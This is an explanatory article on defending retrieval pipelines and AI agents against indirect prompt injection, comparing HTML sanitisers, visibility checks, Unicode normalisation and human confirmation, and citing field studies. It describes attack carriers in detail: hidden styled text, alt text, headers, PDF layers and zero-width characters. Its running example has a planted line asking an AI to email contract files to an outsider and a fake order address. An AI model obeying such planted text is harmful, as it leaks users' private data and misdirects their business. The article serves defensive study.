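# HTML sanitisation and human review as defences against indirect prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation

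## Retrieval pipelines, agents and indirect prompt injection

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages as part of its input. This lets a company use a model to answer questions about its own manuals and contracts, or about web pages newer than the model's training. An agent is a language model that can also call tools over several steps, for example to send email or submit a form.

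Indirect prompt injection can target both retrieval pipelines and agents. An attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read, and the model acts on them even though the user asked for something else. Two common defences are sanitisation and confirmation. Sanitisation removes or neutralises parts of a retrieved document before the model reads it, mostly parts that a person viewing the page would not see. Confirmation requires a person to approve or refuse a specific action, such as sending an email, before the system carries it out.

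### From web page to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG with Wikipedia as the collection. They cut a 2018 copy of it into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that a question and a passage that answers it end up close together. A second network did the same for the question. If d(z) is the vector of chunk z and q(x) the vector of question x, the retriever ranks chunks by

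$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

and passes on the few that score highest, five or ten in their training runs. The last step was very plain. They joined the question and the retrieved text end to end and fed the result to the model that writes the answer.

Newer pipelines keep this shape. For example, a purchasing assistant might help a manufacturer's buyers deal with suppliers. A crawler fetches the suppliers' web pages as HTML, the mix of text and markup from which a browser draws what people see, and a parser extracts the text. The extracted text can include lines that the page's styling makes invisible in a browser, because they are still in the file. The remaining steps follow Microsoft's design guide for RAG systems. The pipeline splits the text into chunks, adds labels such as a title or keywords, computes a vector for each chunk and stores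 everything in an index. All of this can happen weeks before anyone asks a question. When a buyer asks where to send an order for bearings, the retriever picks the best-matching chunks, a coordinating program combines them with the question in one prompt, and the model writes the reply.

Pipeline settings seem to have only a small effect on whether attacks succeed. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a test pipeline over 6,200 social-media-style pages, with planted instructions in some and harmless counterparts for comparison. Changing the chunk size moved the share of successful attacks by at most 2.2 percentage points. Retrieving ten chunks instead of three raised that share slightly for instructions in the HTML.

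### Tools and the agent loop

The purchasing assistant becomes an agent once it has tools. Suppose it can open supplier pages on demand, search a folder of private contracts and send email.

The developer gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs. The model requests a tool call by writing a structured block with the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient, subject and text of an email. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The application reads the block, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from there and may request another call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

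When an agent opens a page in the middle of a task, the page comes back as a tool result and may never pass through the index. Outside text can therefore enter on any turn of the agent's loop, and it stays in the conversation, where it can influence calls several steps later.

The assistant's three tools are also risky in combination, though each is an ordinary thing for a purchasing department to want. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who gets text in front of the model has a way to reach the data and send it out.

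### Why a planted instruction can work

A chat program shows its messages as separate turns, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Before each reply, software converts the whole list of messages into this sequence, adding special markers to show where the user's turn or the model's turn begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". The buyer's question and the supplier's page are both in that sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it.

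Developers try to make models respect role markers by training them to rank the system's instructions above the user's and to treat tool results as information, not commands. No mechanism enforces this learned behaviour. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far models rely on the markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a passage. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, it gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent when they deleted all the markers and 85 percent when they marked the entire conversation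 as user text. The markers had almost no effect on the result, which depended on how the passage was written.

The same measure predicted real hijackings. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier found the least confusion between roles to 70 percent where it found the most. Training has helped somewhat. In a smaller test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands worked at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates to models having memorised what common attacks look like. That would fit the results of human testers, who reach success rates near 100 percent against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

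This problem resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The fix is to send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that this fix has no counterpart for language models, because they draw no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program with high privileges acts on behalf of somebody who has none. He thinks the risk may never go away entirely and that designers should limit what a confused model can do. Lawrence's *AI Injection Attacks* draws the same parallels from browser security but leaves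 open whether someone could build a model that keeps data and instructions apart. The findings on role markers show that present models fail to keep the roles apart, but not whether a better training method could change this.

### Origin, and the attack on the open web

Prompt injection was named in 2022, and at first the attacker was generally the person typing the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user, which they named indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a fetched document resembles running a stranger's code.

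To test the idea, they built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools to search, read the open web page, fetch addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. Every tool served prepared content, so the attacks stayed within the test setup. In one scenario, the assistant read an email containing a planted instruction and forwarded it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then have forwarded it too. In another, the assistant saved the instruction to its notes and followed it again in a later session. They also tested Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page on screen through a browser sidebar. Instructions in HTML comments, which a browser does not display, steered its replies. Bing Chat's filter blocked some requests when a user typed them but let them through when they were in a page.

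The paper demonstrated these attacks without reporting success rates, and some were fragile. For example, comments planted in program code had much less effect on a code-completion tool when they were part of a larger application. The models are also long out of date, but the paper's description of the attack route remains relevant.

People have since planted such instructions on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrasings and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding two other sources brought the total to some 15,300 instructions, about 70 percent of them in parts of the page that a browser does not render. The count is a minimum, since a search for known phrasings misses instructions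 worded differently. Not all the instructions were criminal. Many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems off their content or to detect them, and about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had also found sites set up for theft, with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

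### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker controls some of the content the system retrieves, but not the model, the user's request or the tools.

The user is therefore an honest party and often the victim. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that a filter that inspects only the user's message misses the attack completely, and that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The attacker might publish a web page and wait for the system to find it, or submit a product review or support ticket that ends up in the company's own document store. An email or a shared file can also carry an injection, and so can a plain text file, according to Microsoft's account of its defences. Restricting the system to reputable sites helps little because, as Lawrence observes,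 many of them display comments, advertisements and snippets written by other people.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, uses a wider definition that includes instructions in the tools themselves as well as in the data. Under the narrower model, the email tool does what its developer wrote it to do, although a tool that fetches pages will still return whatever the attacker put on them. The attacker may know something about the defences. Guo and Wei assume an attacker who knows which kinds of markup tend to survive processing but has not seen the model's weights or the system's prompts. An attack designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and it is a harder test than a fixed list of planted texts.

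Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. For a set of queries Q, Guo and Wei define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} I_{\text{follow}}(q)$$

where I is 1 if the model follows the planted instruction on query q and 0 if it does not. With no defence in place they measured 24.9 percent, averaged over five types of carrier, a carrier being the part of a document that holds the planted instruction. Their models were fairly small or old by current standards.

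Other studies measure attack success differently. In their agent test, Ye and colleagues required that the private file reach an outside server, so a model that tried to send it and failed would not count. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages and found that compliance peaked at 8 percent, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input kept the page's structure. The parser described above removes that structure, which may make compliance more likely. Studies also differ over whether the planted text must first compete with other text to be retrieved, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that it will be retrieved. A rate of 8 percent in one paper and 25 percent in another may therefore be weak evidence of which system is safer.

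### One poisoned page and the two defences

Suppose now that an attacker can edit one supplier's page and makes three additions. The first is a line of text, hidden by the page's styling, containing a request for any model that reads it to email the contract files to an outside address. The second is the same request in the alt text of a product photograph, which browsers normally don't display. The third is a visible sentence in the ordinary text of the page that gives a false address for orders and is worded like any other company notice.

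A buyer asks the assistant to order bearings. The assistant opens the page, and all three additions enter the token sequence next to the buyer's request unless something stops them. The model may ignore them. It may also search the contract folder and write a call to the email tool, or write an otherwise normal order addressed to the attacker.

Sanitisation happens after a page is fetched and before the model reads it. Guo and Wei's pipeline sanitises pages as they come in, before the index is built, so each page needs cleaning only once. If an agent opens pages during a task, every tool result needs sanitising. A sanitiser can recognise the hidden line by its styling and can remove the photograph's description, but it has no similar reason to remove the sentence about orders, which looks like the content the buyer wanted.

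Human confirmation takes place after the model requests an action and before the application executes it. If the model asks to send an email, the application holds the request until the user approves or rejects it. Microsoft places this kind of consent last in its sequence of defences, for harms that it cannot otherwise sufficiently detect or mitigate. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

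Both defences need a point where the developer's code can intervene, which some products don't provide. When Anthropic runs a tool on its own servers, as it does for web search and page fetching, the result normally goes back to the model before the application receives anything. A purchasing assistant built that way could still hold outgoing email for the buyer's approval, but it could not sanitise the supplier's page before the model received it.

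## What counts as hidden content in a document

Of the three additions to the supplier's page, a buyer looking at it would see only the false address for orders. The other two are invisible, but an invisible instruction does no harm unless it gets to the model. Hidden content is therefore text that reaches the model but that a person viewing the rendered document does not see. If E(D) is the text that an extractor passes on from document D, and V(D) is the text that a person sees, the hidden content is

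$$H(D) = E(D) \setminus V(D)$$

or whatever is in the first and missing from the second. White text on a white background belongs to H if the extractor keeps it. A note in the page's code that the extractor throws away does not, even though no visitor sees that either.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) detects hidden text using optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. The program takes a block of text from a PDF or web page, makes an image of the smallest area of the page that the block occupies, and runs OCR on the image. Any words in the block that OCR fails to find count as hidden. The area has to be small because the same words may appear visibly nearby, as they could in Murray's own paper, which prints examples of planted instructions. The procedure does not depend on how the text was hidden, and it found the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's test documents,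 which covered nine hiding methods.

The same file can contain hidden content in one system and none in another. A PDF can have layers that are switched off and text placed beyond the edge of the page. The common conversion tool pdftotext ignores both, but Murray reports that ChatGPT received both. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that PDF programs can also display the same file differently, so two colleagues may see different pages.

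The definition also depends on the reader. Murray's OCR software could read near-white text on a white background, which no person would notice, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas to make the software worse at reading faint text. Similarly, an agent that works from screenshots would never receive a page's HTML comments, but it might read faint text that its user can't.

### What survives extraction

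A browser or parser turns an HTML page into a tree, in which words between tags become text nodes. Attributes are values inside a tag, such as a link's address. Comments, which programmers use for notes to each other, are a third type of node. Saxton (2026) explains in *Hidden prompts in web content* that a typical extractor keeps the text nodes and ignores the page's styling rules (CSS). This largely determines which kinds of hidden content survive extraction.

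Styling can therefore hide text from a person without hiding it from a model. A web designer can tell the browser not to display an element, place it thousands of pixels off the screen, match its colour to the background, shrink it to one pixel, make it transparent or cover it with a picture. In each case the words are still in a text node, and the extractor passes them on.

Text extraction usually removes HTML comments because they are not text nodes. They remain if a developer gives the model the page's raw HTML, which may be how the comments in the Bing Chat demonstration reached the model.

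Simple extractors that read only text nodes miss alt text, the written description of an image, because it is stored in an attribute. They also miss ARIA labels, which are part of a web accessibility standard and give screen readers a name for elements such as icon-only buttons. Some pipelines deliberately collect these attributes because they can contain useful information. An agent may also work from the accessibility tree, the version of the page that a browser prepares for screen readers. That tree includes alt text and ARIA labels but omits elements the browser doesn't display, which is nearly the opposite of what a text-node extractor does.

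SVG images are written as code and can contain a title and a description, both of which Guo and Wei extract. Many pages also contain structured data, a block of facts in a format called JSON-LD that search engines read and browsers don't show. According to Mascellino, attackers put instructions in this data in one or both of the theft campaigns that Zscaler found. An extractor that skips scripts will drop it.

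Scripts can also add text after a page has loaded. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam ad with 24 injection attempts on one page, apparently to get past an AI ad reviewer. One was encoded in a script, which decoded it after a delay and inserted it off-screen. A program that only downloads the HTML would miss the decoded text, while an agent using a real browser might receive it.

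Zero-width characters are harder to classify. They are ordinary Unicode characters, with uses such as controlling how neighbouring letters join, but they take up no space on the screen. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which examined attacks on commercial text-analysis services, lists 24 that an attacker could use. They are inside text nodes, so extraction keeps them unless a later step deletes them. If they are inserted between the letters of a word, the word looks the same to a person, but a filter searching for it fails to find it. The person can still see the message, so the only hidden content is the characters that disguise it from the filter.

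A PDF can store text separately from what appears on the page. Scanned contracts often have an invisible text layer over the picture of each page, so that people can search and copy the words. If the layer matches the picture, the document has no hidden content, because every extracted word is also visible. Somebody can hide content by adding words to the layer that are not on the page. A doctored font can also hide content by drawing one letter where the file contains another, so that a person reads one sentence and the extractor passes on a different one.

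Extraction also removes the evidence that text was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that such text is often suspicious because of how it got into the document rather than its content, and that converting a PDF to plain text discards the positions, colours and drawing instructions that would show this. That may help explain why Khodayari and colleagues saw more compliance with plain text than with inputs that kept the page's structure. However, some of the apparent resistance to the fuller inputs was failure to do the task. When the input was the server's complete response, about a quarter of the runs ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long.

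### Two small tests

In September 2026 Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, planted six instructions in it and asked a home-built agent system about the bins. The instructions were in an HTML comment, an element that the browser did not display, white text on a white background, an image's alt text, a one-pixel element and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The comment and the alt text never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, mixed in with the prices and collection days. Only three of those four were hidden content, since any visitor could have read the note.

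Saxton asked the question from a phone, through a run set up like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the correct answer, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. The test covered only one page on one person's system, and most of the instructions asked for things unrelated to bins, such as sending configuration files to a stranger, which probably made them easy to recognise. The extraction result is likely to hold more widely, because Saxton had found earlier that hidden text got through every extractor tried.

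Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, planted much less suspicious text in an algebra quiz. Two versions of the quiz looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge, but the second had additions in its text layer, including a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Howard gave each version to the AI assistants Claude and Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem in the second version, and neither added one to the first.

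Both assistants had noticed something odd. Claude wrote that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and Codex said it was treating embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions. Both also ignored the stranger additions, such as a request to reveal which model they were. The sixth problem may have succeeded because it looked like part of the task. Similarly, in six of the 5,200 runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model identified the planted instruction as an attack but followed it anyway.

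Howard ran each combination of assistant and quiz only once and could not control how either product processed the PDF, so the four answer sheets are not enough to estimate a failure rate. They do show that hidden content can change an agent's work without containing anything that looks like an attack. The hidden content here was a harmless equation, but it could equally have been an extra line in an invoice.

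### Hard cases for the definition

A supplier might keep its delivery terms in a panel that opens when a visitor clicks it. Until then the browser may not display the panel, often because of the same styling rule that hid one of Saxton's instructions. Taken literally, the definition makes the terms hidden when the page loads and visible after the click. It seems better to treat anything a visitor can bring up through normal use of the page as visible, because otherwise an honest answer about delivery would rest on hidden content. However, automatic checks tend to examine the page as loaded. Khodayari and colleagues gave each page 30 seconds to finish loading and then examined its elements, so they would probably have counted an instruction in a closed panel as hidden.

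Text for screen readers is harder to classify. Designers often position phrases such as "skip to main content" off-screen so that blind visitors hear them, and attackers use the same technique. Under the definition, such text is hidden only from sighted visitors. A developer could define V(D) as what any intended reader can perceive, which would count most accessibility text as visible, but an attacker could then make an instruction count as visible by writing it for a screen reader. For a security check, it is safer to define V(D) as what the system's actual user perceives, although the check will then flag a lot of legitimate text.

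Captions are easier to classify. A caption under a photograph is visible text wherever it is in the code. Video subtitles may be in a separate file, which an assistant can read as a transcript even when the viewer has them switched off. That viewer normally hears the same words, but any subtitle text that is not spoken would be hidden unless they turned subtitles on.

Some websites could send AI agents a different page from the one they send people, a practice known as cloaking. The planted instruction might be in large black type at the top of the agent's copy. Murray's procedure would find nothing wrong, because it compares the text of a file with a picture of the same file, and the two agree. To detect this, the person's view has to come from a separate visit to the same address, made the way a person would make it, so that E and V come from two different documents.

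It is not clear how common cloaking is. Khodayari and colleagues relied mostly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages gathered by an automated crawler, and they note that it would miss instructions served only to particular agents. When they revisited pages in January 2026, 1,583 instructions had gone, possibly because the owners had edited the pages or because the servers had recognised an automated browser. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 139 sites that announced whether they had classified their visitor as an AI bot, and 136 had classified it as one. The visitor was a crawler, so this is unsurprising. It shows that some servers already classify their visitors, but not that they send them different text.

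HTTP headers are lines of information that a server sends along with a page, for example to give its format. They are not part of the document, and browsers don't show them on the page. They count as hidden content only when the tool that fetches the page passes them to the model. Andrews found that this happened to Claude models running in a coding agent during routine jobs, such as checking whether a site was online. By default, the models did not act on instructions planted in the headers, but they did in seven of nine runs when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions.

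### Hidden text and malicious text

Most hidden text serves ordinary purposes unrelated to attacks. Alt text and searchable layers in scanned documents help people, and structured data helps search engines. Even hidden text written for AI is mostly harmless. Andrews searched the headers of 217 million responses and found 7,959 sites with a header aimed at AI systems. On 7,271 of these sites, the header pointed to another resource, usually a file describing the site for language models. Only 30 sites had sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

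Hidden instructions meant to override the user's request also have mixed purposes. Murray found one in an academic paper that told any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could catch referees who had used a chatbot to write their reviews. This helped enforce a rule that the referees had presumably agreed to. Of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, only 13 were meant to extract private data, far fewer than site owners had planted to protect their content or detect bots. Hiding an instruction is therefore weak evidence of harmful intent, although a system may have good reason to ignore harmless hidden instructions too.

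Malicious text can also be in plain view. Unit 42 describes a site impersonating a betting company, with a visible footer that recommended the site as the only trustworthy source, though few people read footers. On another site, a visible copyright notice included a request for company information from any recipient who worked at a company. Unit 42 classed this request as an attempt to obtain sensitive data.

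Visible instructions to machines can also be benign. For example, an italicised note near the top of Unit 42's article tells AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. A rule that deleted every sentence addressed to an AI would delete this warning.

### How often real injections are hidden

Khodayari and colleagues sorted their confirmed instructions by where they were. A host here is a single named or numbered server.

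| Location | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | 1,648 |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 | 30% | 330 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | 76 |
| Comments | 675 | 4% | 48 |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | 68 |

The researchers treated only instructions in ordinary HTML elements as possibly visible, so they loaded those pages in a browser to check. Page styling hid 2,703 of these instructions and left 236 visible. The rest were no longer there or were on pages that would not load. Across the full collection, 87 percent of instructions were invisible to visitors. Of the instructions whose visibility could be determined, fewer than 2 percent were visible.

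Khodayari and colleagues measured what visitors see, not what an extractor passes on, so their figure of 87 percent does not establish how many instructions were hidden in the sense defined above. A pipeline that keeps only text nodes would drop the header instructions, which make up half the total. Their test for visibility was also strict. They counted text as concealed if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines. Medium grey text on white can fall just short of that and still be readable to most people. They also counted text outside the visible part of the browser window, which may include some that a visitor could reach by scrolling. Many instructions were concealed in several ways at once, so relaxing either rule might not change the total much.

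The large number of headers also needs careful interpretation, because one server setting can add the same header to every page of a site. Header injections are very rare when counted by site. The researchers found most of the hosts with such headers by entering known injection phrases into two search engines for internet-connected machines. In Common Crawl, they found only 285 hosts with planted instructions of any kind, which is reasonably consistent with the 30 sites that Andrews found in a smaller sample of a later crawl.

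Unit 42 got a quite different result. In its records of web attacks, visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8 percent. Instructions in HTML attributes made up just under 20 percent, and elements that the browser was told not to display made up 16.9 percent. Unit 42 does not list HTTP headers as a method, but this explains only part of the difference, because even among the ordinary HTML elements that Khodayari and colleagues managed to check, only 8 percent of instructions were visible. The two groups also collected their cases differently, Unit 42 from a security company's monitoring and Khodayari and colleagues from a phrase search of a public archive, and neither set is a random sample of attacks.

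Google also searched Common Crawl in 2026 for known injection phrases, then used a language model to judge intent and human reviewers to check the results. Most of the initial matches were visible, harmless text in articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google did not report how many of the real injections were hidden. It found that malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, although most attempts were crude.

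The public-archive studies probably undercount visible attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched mostly for phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, and 99 percent of what they found explicitly tried to replace the model's task. Anyone who writes such a command on a public page has an obvious reason to hide it. The false address on the supplier's page contains no such phrase and does not need to be hidden, so this kind of search would miss it.

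## How sanitisers clean retrieved documents, and how much it helps

A developer who wants to clean the supplier's page can choose from many sanitisers, but most were written to protect browsers from harmful scripts. Removing text that a reader would not see is a separate job, as is Unicode normalisation, which converts text to standard characters and deletes invisible ones. A program that does one of these jobs very well may not do the other two at all.

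### Sanitisers written for browsers

Many websites display text written by strangers, such as comments under an article. If a comment contains a script and the site prints it unchanged, every visitor's browser runs the script, an attack called cross-site scripting. DOMPurify, an open-source library begun in 2014, prevents this by removing the parts of the HTML that could run code.

The library's default settings suit that purpose. They permit CSS, ARIA labels, custom data attributes, alt text and inline styles. DOMPurify deletes scripts with their contents, but when it removes most other forbidden elements it keeps the text inside them. It also removes comments, because they are not on its list of permitted items. It doesn't try to normalise characters or judge whether text is visible, since white text on a white background can't harm a browser.

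With these defaults, all three additions to the supplier's page survive. The hidden line keeps its words and styling, the alt text stays in place, and the false address is ordinary text. A developer can tell DOMPurify to forbid inline styles, but this removes only the styling. The model would still receive the sentence, and a later check for hidden text could no longer detect that it had been hidden. Styling rules in the page's head also disappear, because the library normally returns only the body.

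Browsers now have their own sanitiser, which is also meant to protect the person using the browser. According to MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration*, it removes comments, custom data attributes and some items that could help with spoofing by default.

A cleaner designed for retrieval can also leave hidden text in place. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *HtmlRAG*, wanted to give models HTML instead of plain text, but the pages they collected averaged over 80,000 tokens, more than 90 percent of which was styling, scripts, comments and other clutter. Their cleaner deletes this clutter and clears long attributes, which cuts a page to about 6 percent of its original length, but it keeps text that the styling was hiding. Tan and colleagues call the process almost lossless, which helps models answer questions but also means that hidden instructions can survive.

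### Judging what a person would see

A visibility filter has to work out what the browser would draw. A hidden line's own tag may contain no styling, because the rule that hides it can apply to a container several levels up or come from a separate stylesheet that selects the line by class name. A later rule can also cancel an earlier one. Browsers resolve these rules into computed styles, the final value of every styling property for every element. A filter that reads only inline styles will miss most of these cases.

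Computed styles are sometimes insufficient too. White text is readable on a dark panel, so the filter has to check what is behind the text. To tell whether a picture covers a sentence, it needs the position and size of each item on the page and the order in which the browser paints them. Text hidden by its font is even harder to detect. Murray tested a font that drew every character as a blank. The styling and position of such text look normal, and only an image of the page reveals the problem.

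Murray's comparison of extracted text with OCR can handle all these cases, but it is slow. On a 2021 laptop it took an average of 68 seconds for each of 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, and 44 seconds for each of 119 mostly short documents from the web. It raised three false alarms among the conference papers, all because of OCR errors, and found the planted instruction in all 113 web documents that hid one. However, Murray had found most of those documents by searching for phrases typical of planted instructions. The program runs OCR only on text that resembles phrases on a list of this kind, so it would probably have skipped the hidden quadratic equation in Howard's algebra quiz.

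Office documents allow a faster method, because their file format defines much of what a person sees. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In 19 kinds of location, at least one program extracted text that a person could not see, and in 12 others, at least one dropped text that a person could see. Li's defence, Prism, uses the visibility and formatting rules in the file to work out what a person would see, which takes about half a millisecond. It sends cases that depend on layout to a slower program, which renders the document with several engines and compares the results.

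In one of Li's examples, a cell in a budget spreadsheet stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its format shows figures in thousands. Common extractors pass on the stored number. The file contained no instruction, yet it misled all four chat assistants that Li tested, including ChatGPT and Claude, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials each. Deleting the stored number as hidden content would leave the budget without a total, so the sanitiser has to replace it with the displayed value. Similarly, *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) warns that stripping invisible text misses most of the mismatches it studied in Office files, because the displayed and extracted values are both in the file and the model receives only one of them.

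An equivalent of Prism for web pages would have to do more, because a page can load external stylesheets and change itself with scripts. The developer of the purchasing assistant would probably open each supplier page in an automated browser and read the computed styles and positions. That should catch the hidden line wherever the rule that hides it is defined.

Another approach is to skip text extraction and give the page to a model as an image. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found this to be the strongest defence against PDFs whose text layer differs from the visible page, provided the system always does it. Gemini's web chat appeared to read short PDFs as images, but at 120 pages its behaviour matched text extraction, so a long supplier catalogue could lose the protection that a one-page notice gets. The same paper tested OpenDataLoader, a PDF extraction tool with filters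 for tiny text and switched-off layers. The filters removed some hidden passages but did not check whether the remaining text matched the visible page.

Rendering a document and having a model read the images also costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text, according to Li. Not every system that uses images removes hidden text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a defence called Pictionary, which takes the text that a tool has already returned and draws it in black on a white background. If the extractor had kept the supplier's hidden line, the line would be legible in the new image. Pictionary relies on models being less likely to follow instructions in images, and does not filter out any of the planted text.

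### Unicode normalisation

Guo and Wei normalise text with a standard conversion called NFKC, which replaces variant forms of a character with the ordinary form. For example, it turns the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into normal ones. It does not change zero-width characters, because they are not variants of anything, so Guo and Wei add a step that deletes control characters. NFKC also does not change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so a sanitiser needs a separate table of look-alikes to replace them.

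These conversions can damage legitimate documents. NFKC turns the character ½ into a 1, a slash and a 2, so a bearing listed as 1½ inches can come out as 11/2 inches. Removing certain zero-width characters can change spelling in Persian and several Indian scripts. A rule that replaces every Cyrillic look-alike would garble a supplier's page written in Russian, though a rule limited to words that mix alphabets would do less harm. To limit the damage, a pipeline might use the normalised copy for searching and checking, and take measurements and prices from the original.

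Normalisation deletes the invisible characters that disguise a planted instruction, so that a filter that looks for suspicious phrases can find it. It does not remove the instruction's visible words.

### A sanitiser in four stages

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines these operations to defend software that screens job applications. Applicants sometimes hide instructions in a CV to make the model give them a high score. ResumeShield processes each CV as follows.

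1. It parses the HTML and keeps only the text that it judges a browser would display. Hidden elements go, together with their text, and so do comments, metadata, scripts and styles.
2. It deletes invisible formatting characters and replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones.
3. It searches for phrases that address the evaluator, such as demands for a particular score, and replaces each with a note that something was removed.
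4. It puts the remaining text between two markers, which act as a fence, after deleting any copies of those markers from the CV itself. The operator's part of the prompt tells the model that everything inside the fence is data and that it must not follow instructions found there.

The second stage has to come before the third, because the search would otherwise miss disguised phrases. The fourth stage changes the prompt but not the document's wording, so it is not sanitisation in the sense used here.

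Barach tested ResumeShield on 104 artificial CVs, 72 of which contained a planted instruction. The test covered nine delivery methods, with eight CVs for each. Half the instructions used familiar wording, and the other half were paraphrases meant to get past the third stage. An attack counted as successful if the screener obeyed the instruction, raised the applicant's score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the applicant into the top group.

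| Stages in use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Stage 3 only | 61.1% |
| Stage 1 only | 33.3% |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 16.7% |
| Stage 4 only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

The screener in this test was a program, not a language model, and it followed a fixed rule to obey instructions outside the fence and ignore those inside it. The zeros follow from this design, as Barach acknowledges. A real model would ignore the fenced instructions only some of the time.

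The other rows are more informative, though they too mostly reflect how Barach built the test. Six of the nine delivery methods used styling, comments or metadata, all of which the first stage removes. The other three (zero-width characters, look-alike letters and plain visible text) account for 24 of the 72 attacks, or a third. Half of those 24 were paraphrases, making up 16.7 percent of all attacks. It seems that every paraphrase outside the removed markup got through all three filters.

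Barach also ran a detector that flagged suspicious CVs without changing them. It missed only four attacks, all plain-text paraphrases. It presumably caught the other eight paraphrases that survived sanitisation because of their odd characters, which the sanitiser deleted or replaced before passing the instruction on. When a document contains disguised text, holding it for inspection may therefore be safer than cleaning it and carrying on. Barach recommends sending flagged CVs to a person, partly because rejecting them automatically would penalise applicants with unusual formatting. The detector raised no false alarms on the 32 clean CVs, but 32 artificial documents are too few to establish how often it would wrongly flag real ones.

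The first three stages would only partly clean the supplier's page. The first stage should remove the hidden line if the styling that hides it is in the line's own tag, but the line could survive if the styling is in a separate stylesheet, because ResumeShield checks inline styles and runs without a browser. The third stage would probably miss the line too, since the phrases it looks for concern job applications and would need rewriting for a purchasing assistant. The first stage removes the alt text because it is an attribute, not displayed text. The sentence with the false address passes all three stages because it is visible, uses normal characters and is written to customers. The fence doesn't help either, because the assistant can treat the sentence as data and still use the address.

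ResumeShield's three filters take about 0.15 milliseconds for a short CV, against more than 40 seconds for Murray's program. The comparison is slightly unfair to Murray's program, which was tested on longer documents, including PDFs, which ResumeShield doesn't handle. But most of the gap arises because Murray's program draws the page and reads it back, and ResumeShield doesn't.

### Why cleaning comes before indexing

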